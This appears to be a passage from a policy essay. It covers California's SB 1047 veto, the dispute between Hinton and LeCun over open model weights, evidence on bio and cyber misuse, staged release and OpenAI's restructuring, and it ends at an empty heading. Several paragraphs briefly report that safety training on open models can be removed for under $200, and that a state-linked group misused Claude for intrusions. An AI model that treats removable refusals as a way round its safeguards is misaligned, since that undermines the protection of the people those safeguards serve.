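Newsom vetoed the bill on Sunday 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he thought a state law might well be justified if Congress did nothing. But he objected to how the bill decided which models to regulate.

Newsom wrote that "smaller, specialized models" might be as dangerous as the expensive ones, or more so, and that a law covering only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He was right that size is a poor measure of danger. The Assembly's privacy committee had conceded in June that a model trained with a tenth of the bill's computing threshold might one day cause a critical harm, and that models above the threshold might prove harmless. The bill would not have covered a small model trained on biological data, a gap that President Biden's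 2023 order had avoided.

Newsom's objection that the bill left out smaller models was a strange reason for a veto. Opponents had spent months complaining that the bill might reach small developers, and Wiener had added the $100 million threshold to reassure them. Mowshowitz, who went through the veto message line by line, thought Newsom would have been even more likely to veto a bill that covered smaller models. He also noticed that Newsom had first worried about a chilling effect on small developers and then complained that the bill left them out. If small models are dangerous too, the state could pass a second law to cover them while still regulating the large ones.

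Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used "in high-risk environments", for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. In an example from a news report that Mowshowitz quotes, a small model might help run an electrical grid while a large one answers customers' questions. Newsom's objection was close to LeCun's and Andrew Ng's position.

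But SB 1047 set no standards for functions. Its duties fell on the company that trained a covered model, so a shop that used the model to answer customers would have had no obligations. Rules about use suit hospitals and power companies, which regulators can find and which generally try to obey the law. Such rules do little to stop a terrorist, as the academics had argued in September. Mowshowitz pointed out that nobody can enforce them once a developer has published the weights.

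Use-based rules could also burden far more businesses. Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, agreed with Mowshowitz about this. He gave the example of one of Newsom's own executive orders, which required companies seeking state contracts to document every way they used generative AI.

Newsom wanted any law to rest on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", presumably meaning evidence of what models can do and how fast that is changing. He praised the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body, for working on "demonstrable risks".

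Newsom's best point was that evidence was missing. In August, Hinton, Bengio and their co-signatories had called the dangers probable without showing how probable they were. But the bill would have produced some of that evidence by requiring developers to test their models, publish their safety protocols and report incidents. Past cases also can't prove the risk of a new kind of catastrophe, and Newsom had just said that California shouldn't wait for one.

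In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that Newsom faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and that the governor's office had not raised these objections while there was still time to amend it. He was less persuasive when he answered Newsom's request for evidence by citing the standing of his supporters. He called it "patently absurd" to imply that the bill lacked an empirical basis, because "some of the leading AI minds on the planet" had crafted it.

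The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. The bill's 30 Senate votes in August would have been enough, but its 48 Assembly votes were six short. Neither house held an override vote.

### Whose names reached the officials

Hinton and Bengio appeared in the legislature's documents on the bill mainly at the start. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), described them as Turing Award winners and "godfathers" of modern AI. The committee's staff were citing their signatures on the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, not their support for the bill. The same paragraph lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had also signed.

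In July the Assembly's judiciary committee quoted a letter in which the bill's supporters said that "the three most cited AI researchers of all time" had warned policymakers about irresponsible development. The quoted passage did not name the researchers. LeCun was not one of them, but a legislator who knew that he had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio might easily have assumed he was.

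By the time of the final votes, the legislature's bill analyses no longer mentioned the scientists. In August, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection prepared the Assembly's floor analyses, which summarise a bill for members about to vote. The committee quoted a warning from employees of AI companies but did not mention Hinton, Bengio, LeCun or Li. The Senate's analyses of the final bill and the veto don't mention them either. These omissions are weak evidence that legislators had forgotten the scientists, because such analyses mostly record organisations' positions, and Wiener's office was advertising Hinton's and Bengio's support in press releases that week.

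Opponents relied on Fei-Fei Li. Her article in Fortune appeared on 6 August, and three days later CalChamber (2024) summarised it for its members, introducing her as the "Godmother of AI". Lofgren, Eshoo and six other California Democrats in Congress cited the article prominently when they wrote to Newsom opposing the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, who represents San Francisco, also cited it. In a statement that month, she called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" and wrote that people viewed Li as "California's top AI academic and researcher".

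Pelosi's choice of words may help to explain why Li was cited more widely than LeCun. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all worked outside California. Li was a Stanford professor whom California politicians could present as their own expert, and she did not work for a company lobbying against the bill, although Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her start-up.

Newsom named no scientist in his veto message, but on the same day he announced that he had enlisted experts to advise the state, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported. The announcement listed Li first and again called her the "godmother of AI". The others were Tino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. They were to help develop "responsible guardrails" for deploying generative AI. Newsom also told state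 agencies to expand their work on catastrophic risks. The experts' report later influenced SB 53, which he signed in 2025.

Newsom gave a leading role to Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed the bill, and none to Hinton or Bengio, who had supported it. It is not on record whether Li influenced his veto or whether he picked her afterwards because she agreed with it.

LeCun does not appear in the legislature's August analyses or the veto message, and he was not a member of the working group. In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, Ng likewise named Li, not LeCun, as a link to politicians. Ng also thanked Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, and Chris Lengerich, who had published a legal analysis of the bill. LeCun was one of many people in the campaign against the bill, and his audience was mostly other developers.

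### Rival explanations of the veto

Most of the bill's supporters blamed the veto on lobbying by the technology industry. Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* attributes it to an industry "pressure campaign" and argues that companies mainly wanted to avoid liability. The campaign certainly existed, and Ng counted the investors Marc Andreessen and Roelof Botha among the bill's influential opponents.

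People who had worked for the bill singled out Ron Conway, an investor who is one of Newsom's closest allies and largest donors. In 2021, Conway gave $200,000 to the campaign against Newsom's recall and helped rally technology companies behind him. Conway reportedly lobbied against SB 1047, as did LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan of Y Combinator. The claim that Newsom vetoed the bill to repay a favour is an inference made by the bill's supporters just after their defeat.

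Lobbying doesn't by itself explain why Newsom vetoed the bill when legislators, who heard from the same companies, passed it by three to one in both houses. Newsom may have been easier to persuade because he needed donors on a larger scale, or because opponents could concentrate on him alone in September. Both explanations are plausible but unproven.

Senior members of Newsom's own party opposed the bill publicly, in a letter from Congress and a statement from Pelosi. Their opposition made it much easier politically for him to veto a Democrat's bill that a Democratic legislature had passed, because he was no longer siding largely with business. Some of the bill's supporters suspected that Pelosi wanted to deny a victory to Wiener, who might one day compete with her daughter Christine for Pelosi's House seat. They offered no evidence, and Pelosi hardly needed that motive, given how many of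 her constituents and donors work in technology.

Mowshowitz listed Newsom's presidential hopes among the likely causes of the veto. Those hopes could explain either signing the bill to please Californians, who favoured it by 62 to 25, or vetoing it to please wealthy donors. Unless someone can show which group he was courting, his ambition adds nothing to the case about lobbying.

Mowshowitz also allowed for the possibility that Newsom was sincerely worried about the industry. This explanation has the best direct support, because Newsom expressed the worry himself before the veto. Near the top of his veto message, he boasted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He had also signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the previous 30 days, mostly about specific and familiar problems such as deepfakes. That record is consistent with a governor who was willing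 to regulate particular uses of AI but reluctant to burden the companies that build the models. He may have acquired his worry from the people who lobbied him, in which case this explanation is hard to separate from the first.

The most likely explanation combines these accounts. Newsom feared for an important industry whose leaders had influence with him, and prominent Democrats made it politically safe for him to act on that fear.

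### Did the scientists' disagreement matter?

Famous scientists on both sides may also have allowed politicians to treat the science as unsettled, regardless of which side had more signatures. Inconclusive evidence would then have been a respectable reason for Newsom to give for the veto, even if he had motives he could hardly have stated, such as protecting his donors.

The Assembly passed the bill despite visible disagreement among experts, which suggests that such disagreement is not enough to stop politicians from acting. LeCun had been attacking the bill since June, and Li's article was three weeks old when the Assembly voted. Many members may have reasoned as the privacy committee had in June, when it quoted a think tank's argument that governments should prepare rules in advance because the future of AI is so uncertain. Members who accepted that argument would not have seen a dispute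 between Hinton and LeCun as a reason to wait.

Pelosi cited an authority who agreed with her, much as Wiener had cited Hinton and Bengio. She and the bill's other critics in Congress did not base their case on the split among scientists either, but the split helped her because it meant she had a suitable authority to cite.

In his veto message, Newsom described the choice of threshold as part of a "global discussion" and insisted that any California law be based on "empirical evidence and science", which implied that SB 1047 was not. He would have found this much harder to write if every leading AI researcher had supported the bill. But he didn't mention the researchers' disagreement, and nobody has shown that he had it in mind.

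The number of signatures doesn't seem to have mattered. The letter LeCun signed urging a veto had somewhat more names than the academics' and employees' letters combined. Wiener's office cited a survey in which 70% of AI researchers wanted their field to give safety more priority, and 73% had substantial or extreme concern about AI falling into the hands of dangerous groups. The survey was a better measure of the profession's views than either side's signatures, which came from volunteers, but its respondents were not judging SB 1047. Newsom mentioned none of these figures. He may have ignored them because he thought the experts were split, or because he had already made up his mind.

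Newsom's choice of Li is more telling. He needed a respected scientist who doubted the bill so that he could promise a science-based alternative on the day of the veto. LeCun was more famous, but he worked for Meta, and appointing him would have looked like handing the job to the industry. Newsom would still have had Li's support if LeCun had stayed silent, but he would have had a harder time finding a scientist to back him if Li had.

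## Hinton's comparison of releasing weights to selling fissile material

SB 1047 would have let developers publish the weights of most models, but Hinton wanted a stricter rule. On 9 February 2024, two days after Wiener introduced the bill, he told a conference in Toronto that regulators should stop companies from releasing large models openly, and compared such releases to selling nuclear weapons in a shop. He later compared them to selling fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. The later comparison depends on claims about costs and barriers that anyone can check.

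### From nuclear weapons to fissile material

Hinton's first nuclear comparison was about AI in general. In May, Fortune (2023) reported that he had likened the technology to the birth of nuclear weapons and regretted much of his work. After a public lecture in Cambridge on 25 May (CSER, *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*, 2023), he told Tech Monitor that open source "enables more crazies to do crazy things". He thought it might be better if a few big companies, preferably in several countries, developed AI and the means of controlling it.

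By July 2023, Bengio was repeating one of Hinton's nuclear comparisons to the Senate. That autumn, Hinton used another against LeCun. Jain (2023), in *Let's Open Source Nuclear Weapons Too*, reported on 1 November that Hinton had mocked LeCun's defence of open-source AI by sarcastically proposing to open-source nuclear weapons as well.

In Toronto, Hinton said that open-sourcing big models was like "being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", an electronics chain. Balakrishnan and McIntyre (2024) wrote in *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says* that he wanted regulators to close off the models' source code. But he went on to say that bad actors could fine-tune the models, which they can't do with source code alone, so his real concern was the weights.

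He repeated the point that August at a conference in Las Vegas, where he called the publication of weights "crazy" because cybercriminals could take them and fine-tune them. Buntz (2024) added in *The Godfather of AI weighs in on engineering controls for superintelligent AI* that training a large model can cost more than $100 million, far more than most criminal groups can afford. In an interview for the Nobel Prize's website, *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he said that AI would soon make it fairly easy to design something like Covid, so one person could cause "endless chaos", and that published weights would make this even easier. He also mentioned that phishing attacks had risen by 1,200% in a year, probably because of language models, but this is poor evidence against open weights because closed models can also write phishing emails.

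The Radio Shack remark exaggerates, because nobody who downloads a model gets a finished weapon. Hinton avoided this exaggeration when he compared releasing weights to selling fissile material in an interview with Curt Jaimungal, Theories of Everything's *Why the Godfather of AI Now Fears His Creation* (18 January 2025). He argued that Alabama has no atomic bomb because fissile material is hard to get. Training a large model is hard too, and a company that publishes the weights removes that difficulty for everyone else.

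### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Few people can make an atomic bomb, because producing the fissile material is so difficult and expensive.
2. For dangerous AI, the equivalent step is the original training of a large model.
3. A company that publishes the weights gives away the product of that step.
4. Adapting the weights to a harmful purpose is cheap.
5. Nobody can reverse a release.
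6. Governments should therefore forbid companies to release the weights of large models.

The premise about fissile material is well supported. In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory in California asked three young physicists with no access to secrets to design a bomb. Within about three years they had a credible design, but no uranium or plutonium to build it with. Muth (2025), in *Open-Source Nukes*, argues that the scarcity and careful custody of fissile material protect the world better than secrecy about how to build a weapon, though he calls this a minority view.

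Few people dispute that publishing weights gives away the result of training and cannot be undone. On adaptation, Hinton told the comedian Jon Stewart in October 2025 that the training that teaches a model to behave is "fairly superficial" and that somebody else can easily overcome it, according to the transcript in The Singju Post. The experiments on Llama 2 support this claim.

But the conclusion doesn't follow from these five premises alone, because all of them could be true of a very large model that was good only at translating poetry. Hinton also needs to show that the adapted model would be dangerous enough to outweigh the benefits of publishing it, and that its users couldn't get the same help elsewhere. These are the points he and LeCun disagree on.

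### What the costs show

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had cost the United States about $1.89 billion by the end of 1945. About $1.19 billion went to Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium, and $390 million to Hanford, which made plutonium. Those two sites accounted for 84% of the spending, compared with 4% for Los Alamos, where scientists designed and assembled the weapons.

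| | Difficult step | Adaptation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, to 1945 | $1.58 billion for uranium and plutonium | $74 million for Los Alamos | 21 to 1 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion weights | About $1.7 million for training | Under $200 to remove the safety training | Over 8,000 to 1 |

On these figures, training dominates the cost of a modified model even more than fissile material dominated the cost of the bomb. The gap also tends to widen. Training a model with *N* weights on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* operations, and fine-tuning it on *d* tokens takes about 6*Nd*. The size of the model cancels out, leaving a ratio of *D*/*d*. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens and the largest Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion, so for the same amount of fine-tuning data the ratio was more than seven times as large. (Real costs include overheads, which is why the ratio in dollars is lower than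 the ratio in operations.)

The $74 million spent at Los Alamos produced working bombs, whereas the $200 produced a model that no longer refused requests. Someone who wants to start an epidemic must still obtain a pathogen, grow it and spread it, and the weights supply neither the materials nor the practical skill. In a cyberattack, the weapon is mostly software. Hinton's comparison is therefore closest for cyberattacks, which mostly cause financial losses, and looser for biological weapons, which could kill as many people as a nuclear bomb.

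### Copying, theft and rivals

Unlike model weights, which people can copy without limit, plutonium is finite. The seller no longer has what was sold, the buyer can build only so many bombs with it, and inspectors can weigh what is left. Hinton's side can answer that unlimited copying makes publication worse than a sale. Lawrence Lessig, who signed the August 2024 letter with Hinton, made a similar point in Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, where he described a model with freely available weights as a bomb that a developer gives away, perhaps with no means of defusing it.

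Easy copying also makes weights harder to control. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, notes that export controls on software and data have historically worked far less well than controls on physical goods. If Muth is right that governments stop bombs by guarding materials rather than information, the things to guard in AI may also be physical. Advanced chips resemble fissile material more than weights do, because they are scarce and few companies can make them. Stuart Russell has suggested building chips with a security lock that users could not remove, according to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026). Nobody has shown, however, that such a lock could distinguish dangerous computations from harmless ones.

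Another objection is that keeping weights private may not keep them safe. Meta restricted access to the first LLaMA's weights, but within days anyone could download them. Smugglers have also stolen small amounts of weapons-grade uranium, though, and nobody concludes that governments should therefore sell it. A thief has to break in and usually has no reason to share what he takes. Keeping weights private probably protects poorly against a major government's spies but much better against the criminals and lone fanatics Hinton mentions most.

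Rivals can also get much of a closed model's ability without stealing its weights. In One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), Hinton explained distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one's predictions, and said that Chinese models such as DeepSeek's were probably made this way. Developers can do this by putting questions to the larger model, but there is no similar way to acquire uranium or plutonium.

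Publishers of open models do catch up, whether by distillation or by their own research. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models on 70 tests of specific cyber skills (Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, performed most like Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out 4.3 months earlier. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell between closed models from August and November 2025. Overall, the open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten through most of 2025, though the lag was somewhat longer on simulated attacks with many steps. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe*, put the gap at about 15% in performance, which is harder to interpret because it doesn't show how long a ban would delay anything.

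The AISI figures measure the lag from the day a closed model went on sale. Companies have their models for some time before that, so the lag behind the best existing model is longer. Even so, a government that banned its own companies from publishing weights could expect to delay the spread of a capability by months, not decades, unless other countries did the same. An American ban would not have applied to Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026) reported that the model performed near the frontier and that Moonshot had promised to make its weights downloadable.

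A delay of a few months can still help if a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, because defenders who get it first can repair many of them before attackers can download something similar. The same delay helps much less against a biological weapon, because a government can't build up vaccine factories and DNA order screening in half a year.

### Peaceful uses and concentrated power

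Hinton has pointed out the biggest weakness in any nuclear comparison. Asked in the *One Decision* interview about a disarmament treaty for AI, he replied that AI is mostly very good, especially for healthcare and education, whereas nuclear weapons "are only good for blowing things up". He recalled that Americans had tried to release natural gas in Colorado with atomic explosions, which did not go well. He added that AI is much harder to monitor than weapons, because an inspector would need access to everybody's servers. He was explaining why the world can't stop AI development, which is consistent with his call to keep weights private. But the benefits he described also count against a ban on publishing weights.

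Fissile material is a better comparison than a bomb because it has peaceful uses. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3% to 5%, while weapons typically use about 90%. International rules are much looser for uranium enriched below 20%. If governments followed this example, they would restrict models according to the danger they posed instead of banning every large one.

Openness also has benefits that a company selling access can't easily match. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that an AI can truly belong to its user only if its weights are open, and imagines a future in which this separates free farmers from serfs, but it accepts that openness removes any chance of keeping criminals out. Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, which sells the chips that people need to run open models, said in July 2026 that such models strengthen cybersecurity (Combs 2026,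 *Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM among companies endorsing open-weight AI models*). Defenders can run an open model on confidential code without sending the code to anyone.

LeCun mainly fears that a ban on open weights would concentrate power, and Hinton's own remarks partly support that concern. In the *One Decision* interview, Hinton called Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg oligarchs and asked whether anyone trusted them to control AI. Yet a ban would leave the best models with men like them. Hinton's answer is that governments should regulate the companies, though he said in the same interview that politicians were bending to pressure from the technology industry.

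Nuclear policy offers a precedent for accepting some concentration. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only five countries as nuclear-weapon states. The other parties agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in return for a promise of peaceful nuclear technology and a commitment to work towards disarmament. Hinton's comparison includes only the prohibition, whereas an equivalent bargain for AI would also have to give the public something in exchange for the lost access, such as cheap services or supervised use of the weights for researchers.

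### The test of marginal risk

Many defenders of open weights think the whole comparison starts from the wrong question. They would ask how much danger a release adds to what already exists, its marginal risk. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues turned this into a series of questions for anyone who claims that open models create a threat:

- What exactly is the threat, and who would carry it out?
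- How great is it already, without open models?
- What defences exist?
- What evidence is there that open models make it worse?
- How hard would it be to defend against the added danger?
- What is uncertain, and what does the analysis assume?

They found that research up to then was too thin to establish the marginal risk of open models. Fissile material clearly adds risk, because it has no readily available substitute and there is no good defence against a nuclear explosion in a city. The risk added by open weights varies from one threat to another. Search engines already help people write fraudulent emails, and spam filters catch many of them. Open image generators have added far more to the production of synthetic child abuse images, for which modified open models have become the most common tools. That harm is serious and already happening, but it is not the kind that a nuclear comparison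 suggests.

Marginal risk also helps answer the objection that withholding a model only delays the harm. Suppose a release would cause *h* of harm and *b* of benefit each year, and a rival will publish an equivalent model in *t* years regardless. Withholding it then prevents *ht* of harm and forgoes *bt* of benefit. If the rates are steady, withholding is better whenever *h* exceeds *b*, and a shorter delay only makes the advantage of withholding smaller. The case for withholding is stronger if defenders use the delay well.

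But the test has its own weakness when developers apply it to one release at a time. Each published model becomes part of what already exists, so the next developer can truthfully say that its slightly stronger model adds little. A series of such releases could greatly increase the danger even though each one passed. A regulator would also need to compare each new model with a fixed limit, not only with the last release.

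### LeCun's printing press

LeCun prefers a comparison with the printing press. In his keynote at UN Open Source Week in 2026, which Belshaw transcribed, he likened restricting AI for security reasons to restricting the press in the fifteenth century, and called it "medieval obscurantism". He made the same comparison that June at the VivaTech fair in Paris, in response to American restrictions on the distribution of Anthropic's most advanced models. According to TechCentral.ie, he said "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no", and argued that printing let everyone read the Bible and made people smarter.

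The comparison to printing is strong. Printing spread dangerous pamphlets as well as useful books and contributed to long religious wars in Europe, yet hardly anyone now wishes that rulers had suppressed it. People who make this comparison often contrast Europe with the Ottoman Empire, where printing in Arabic script did not take hold until the eighteenth century, though historians dispute whether the sultans ever formally banned it. The example illustrates how censors tend to notice immediate harm and miss benefits that take generations to appear.

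Printed books require more of their readers than AI requires of its users. A chemistry textbook is of little use to someone who doesn't understand chemistry, while a model can explain each step, correct mistakes and, for software, do the work itself. Books also spread slowly enough for societies to adapt, and no single reader of a sixteenth-century pamphlet could have used it to kill thousands of people.

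Even in the United States, which strongly protects publishing, a judge in 1979 temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after other publications revealed similar information. No terrorist has built a hydrogen bomb since. LeCun could cite this as proof that censorship fails and that the feared disaster doesn't follow. Hinton could reply that the disaster didn't follow because the fissile material stayed locked up, and that published weights, unlike a magazine article, give people the product of the hard step, which is training the model.

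Each man's comparison assumes an answer to the disputed question of how much damage misuse of AI could do. If the damage is limited, a free society can absorb it as Europe absorbed printing, and the benefits will probably be larger. But the average effect of a technology is a poor guide if one misuse could kill millions. Only evidence about how much models can help an attacker can settle which comparison fits.

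### What tests of misuse have found

The evidence on biological risk is mixed. In a 2025 test of practical virology questions, the best model scored about 44%, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions chosen to suit their specialities. In May 2025, Anthropic added stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons.

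A model that answers questions well may not help someone succeed in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a sequence of virology tasks, some with AI and the internet and others with the internet alone. About 5% of the AI group completed the core sequence, compared with nearly 7% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but the trial was too small to show whether that was also chance. Trials like this are the most relevant kind of evidence because they measure marginal risk directly, but this one tested models from mid-2025, and those of late 2026 are much more capable.

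In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. It had first fine-tuned the larger one to be as dangerous as it could make it in biology and hacking. The result was still weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI itself had rated below its high-risk level. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability available from open models but would not greatly advance it. This was a far better test than asking a model whether it would refuse, because it measured what a determined user could get from the weights. But OpenAI had an interest in the result, and the marginal-risk test can allow one slight increase after another.

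The AISI results leave little doubt that people can now download models with serious capability for cyberattacks. Closed models can be misused too. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. But Anthropic noticed, closed the accounts and warned the victims, none of which the publisher of an open model could have done.

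Fine-tuning easily removes a released model's trained refusals, but developers have had more success with leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data. In 2025 researchers at EleutherAI and AISI, among others, trained small models on data filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. The models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material for far longer than models with safeguards added afterwards, and showed no loss of unrelated skills. They could still use dangerous information if a user supplied it, for example through a search tool. Nobody knows whether filtering would work as well for a frontier model, which might work out some of what it had not read. Filtering is also unlikely to help much with hacking, because attack and defence require largely the same skills.

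### Staged release

A developer can release a model in stages instead of publishing everything at once or nothing at all. It gives more people access at each stage and stops if it finds a serious problem. It might begin with its own testers, then let security researchers and other defenders use the model, then sell access to the public, and publish the weights only after months of experience. OpenAI did something similar in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, publishing four versions of increasing size between February and November. By the end, it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

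Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) argues for a path between open and closed release, as do Özcan and colleagues. The company, which publishes its own open-weight models, proposes that developers ask whether a model is safe and whether the world is ready for it, and then choose "the most open option the evidence supports". It is also studying whether developers can separate dangerous capabilities from general intelligence, which would let them publish a model that is useful for most purposes but lacks the most dangerous skills.

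Staged release fits Bengio's view that openness is not an end in itself, and it gives LeCun's side the prospect of eventual publication, which a permanent ban would rule out. Elizabeth Seger of the think tank Demos, whose 2023 paper examined alternatives to full release, said in the Hear This Idea episode *Elizabeth Seger on Open Source AI* that people broadly agree a model could one day be too risky to open. It is hard to recognise such a model in time.

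One practical difficulty is that experience with a closed model is a poor guide to what people will do once they can modify it, so the developer must also test deliberately altered versions, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Another is that the last step is as irreversible as any other release, so governments need to test a model before its weights are public. AISI planned to run its cyber tests on Kimi K3 only after Moonshot had published the weights, which was too late to inform the decision to release them, though the results could still help people prepare for the model's effects.

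A guest on Lawfare's podcast in May 2025 questioned the assumption behind all such schemes, that controlling access to models is the main or even the only effective way to prevent disaster. Companies that make DNA to order can refuse to make dangerous sequences, and software makers can fix flaws in their products. These measures work whichever model an attacker uses, including one a foreign company has already published. But they are slow and incomplete, which is a reason to pursue them alongside staged release.

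### When the comparison would hold

Releasing a model's weights would be comparable to selling fissile material if four things were true. First, someone could cheaply modify the model to supply the hardest missing step in an attack capable of killing thousands. Second, many more people could carry out the remaining steps than could carry out the whole attack today. Third, no equally useful model was already available for download. Fourth, defenders could not fix the vulnerability before someone exploited it.

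In biology, this means a model that can do more than pass a virology exam. It can guide someone with ordinary scientific training through making and spreading a dangerous pathogen, including the failures that defeat most beginners. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* argues that releasing models able to help people make biological weapons would cause many deaths in expectation, because the necessary defences are not in place. It adds that much stricter screening of DNA orders would reduce the danger. The threshold therefore depends on the world's defences as well as on the model. Unlike weapons-grade uranium, which is dangerous in any country, a model that is too risky to publish in 2026 might be acceptable once laboratories can no longer order the genes of a deadly virus.

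For cyberattacks, the equivalent of fissile material would be a model that let small groups repeatedly disable hospitals, power grids or payment systems faster than engineers could restore them. A model that only made ransomware cheaper would do great damage, but the comparison would be a stretch.

Llama 2 was nowhere near either level when Hinton began making these comparisons, and a ban on all large models would have given up real benefits to prevent a danger that did not yet exist. The danger is harder to dismiss in late 2026. Anthropic could not rule out that a model it released in May 2025 would seriously help someone make a biological weapon, and open models have since overtaken that generation in many skills. Russell warned in November 2026 that within a year open-weight models could pose a threat comparable to giving weapons to billions of people. That is a forecast, and the laboratory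 trial is a reason to doubt that the danger has already arrived, but developers should still test what a malicious user could turn the next model into before they publish it.

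## Hinton, Bengio and the restructuring of OpenAI

If companies keep the weights of their best models private, as Hinton wants, their directors decide what happens to those models. OpenAI's directors were unusual because they ran a charity that controlled the company. In 2024 OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047 that summer, proposed to end this arrangement, and Hinton joined the campaign to stop it. The decision did not require legislation because it lay with two state attorneys general, who enforce charity law.

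### A charity in control of a company

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its legal purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

Donors gave OpenAI about $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk, according to OpenAI (2024). By 2019 OpenAI's leaders thought they would need about $10 billion, far more than they could raise in donations. They therefore created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. The nonprofit's board controlled it, and a cap limited what investors could earn. The first investors could collect at most 100 times their stake, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit.

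The subsidiary's operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit. Microsoft, its largest backer, had no right to any AGI that OpenAI built. OpenAI also promised in its charter to stop competing with any safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead.

The charity had less control in practice than on paper. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, then reinstated him within days after he threatened to rebuild OpenAI inside Microsoft and about 90% of the staff backed him.

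On 27 December 2024, OpenAI published its plan to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The PBC would "run and control" the business. The nonprofit would own shares in it and spend its money on health care, education and science. OpenAI argued that rivals were investing hundreds of billions of dollars, and that investors putting in that much wanted ordinary shares and "less structural bespokeness".

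### Why two attorneys general could intervene

OpenAI is a Delaware corporation, and under Delaware law the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state, wherever they were set up. Either official could have gone to court to stop the plan.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review on 9 October 2024, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI published its detailed proposal more than eleven weeks later. Jennings worked with her California counterpart, Rob Bonta.

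Blue Cross of California was a precedent for letting a charity convert if the public got a fair price. After it moved assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s, it gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen estimated that control of OpenAI was worth at least $30 billion, on top of the nonprofit's other interests (The Markup, 2025). Hinton's allies rejected this approach because they thought no price would be enough.

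### Hinton's statement and Musk's lawsuit

Musk had sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing its leaders of abandoning the purpose he had donated money to support. At the end of December, Encode, the youth-led group that had co-sponsored SB 1047, submitted a brief asking the court to block the restructuring. Its lawyers argued that AGI might transform society within a few years, so no payment could compensate the nonprofit for losing control over it.

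Encode (2024) published a statement from Hinton with the brief. He said that OpenAI had made safety promises and enjoyed tax and other benefits as a nonprofit, and that letting it "tear all of that up when it becomes inconvenient" would send a very bad message to others. This was a better argument than some he had signed for SB 1047, because a charity should keep its promises even if AI turns out to be fairly safe. Stuart Russell, who also gave Encode a statement, based his argument on the danger of AI, saying the board would be giving up its ability to stop OpenAI from exposing humanity to existential risk.

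The lawsuit associated Hinton awkwardly with Musk, who owned a competing AI developer, xAI. Gizmodo presented Hinton's statement as part of a coalition forming behind Musk's case. Meta, where LeCun still worked, had also sided with Musk that month.

In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring. She questioned whether Musk could bring the claim about OpenAI's charitable purpose but stressed that the attorneys general could, so by then the campaigners were better off writing to them.

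### "Not for Private Gain"

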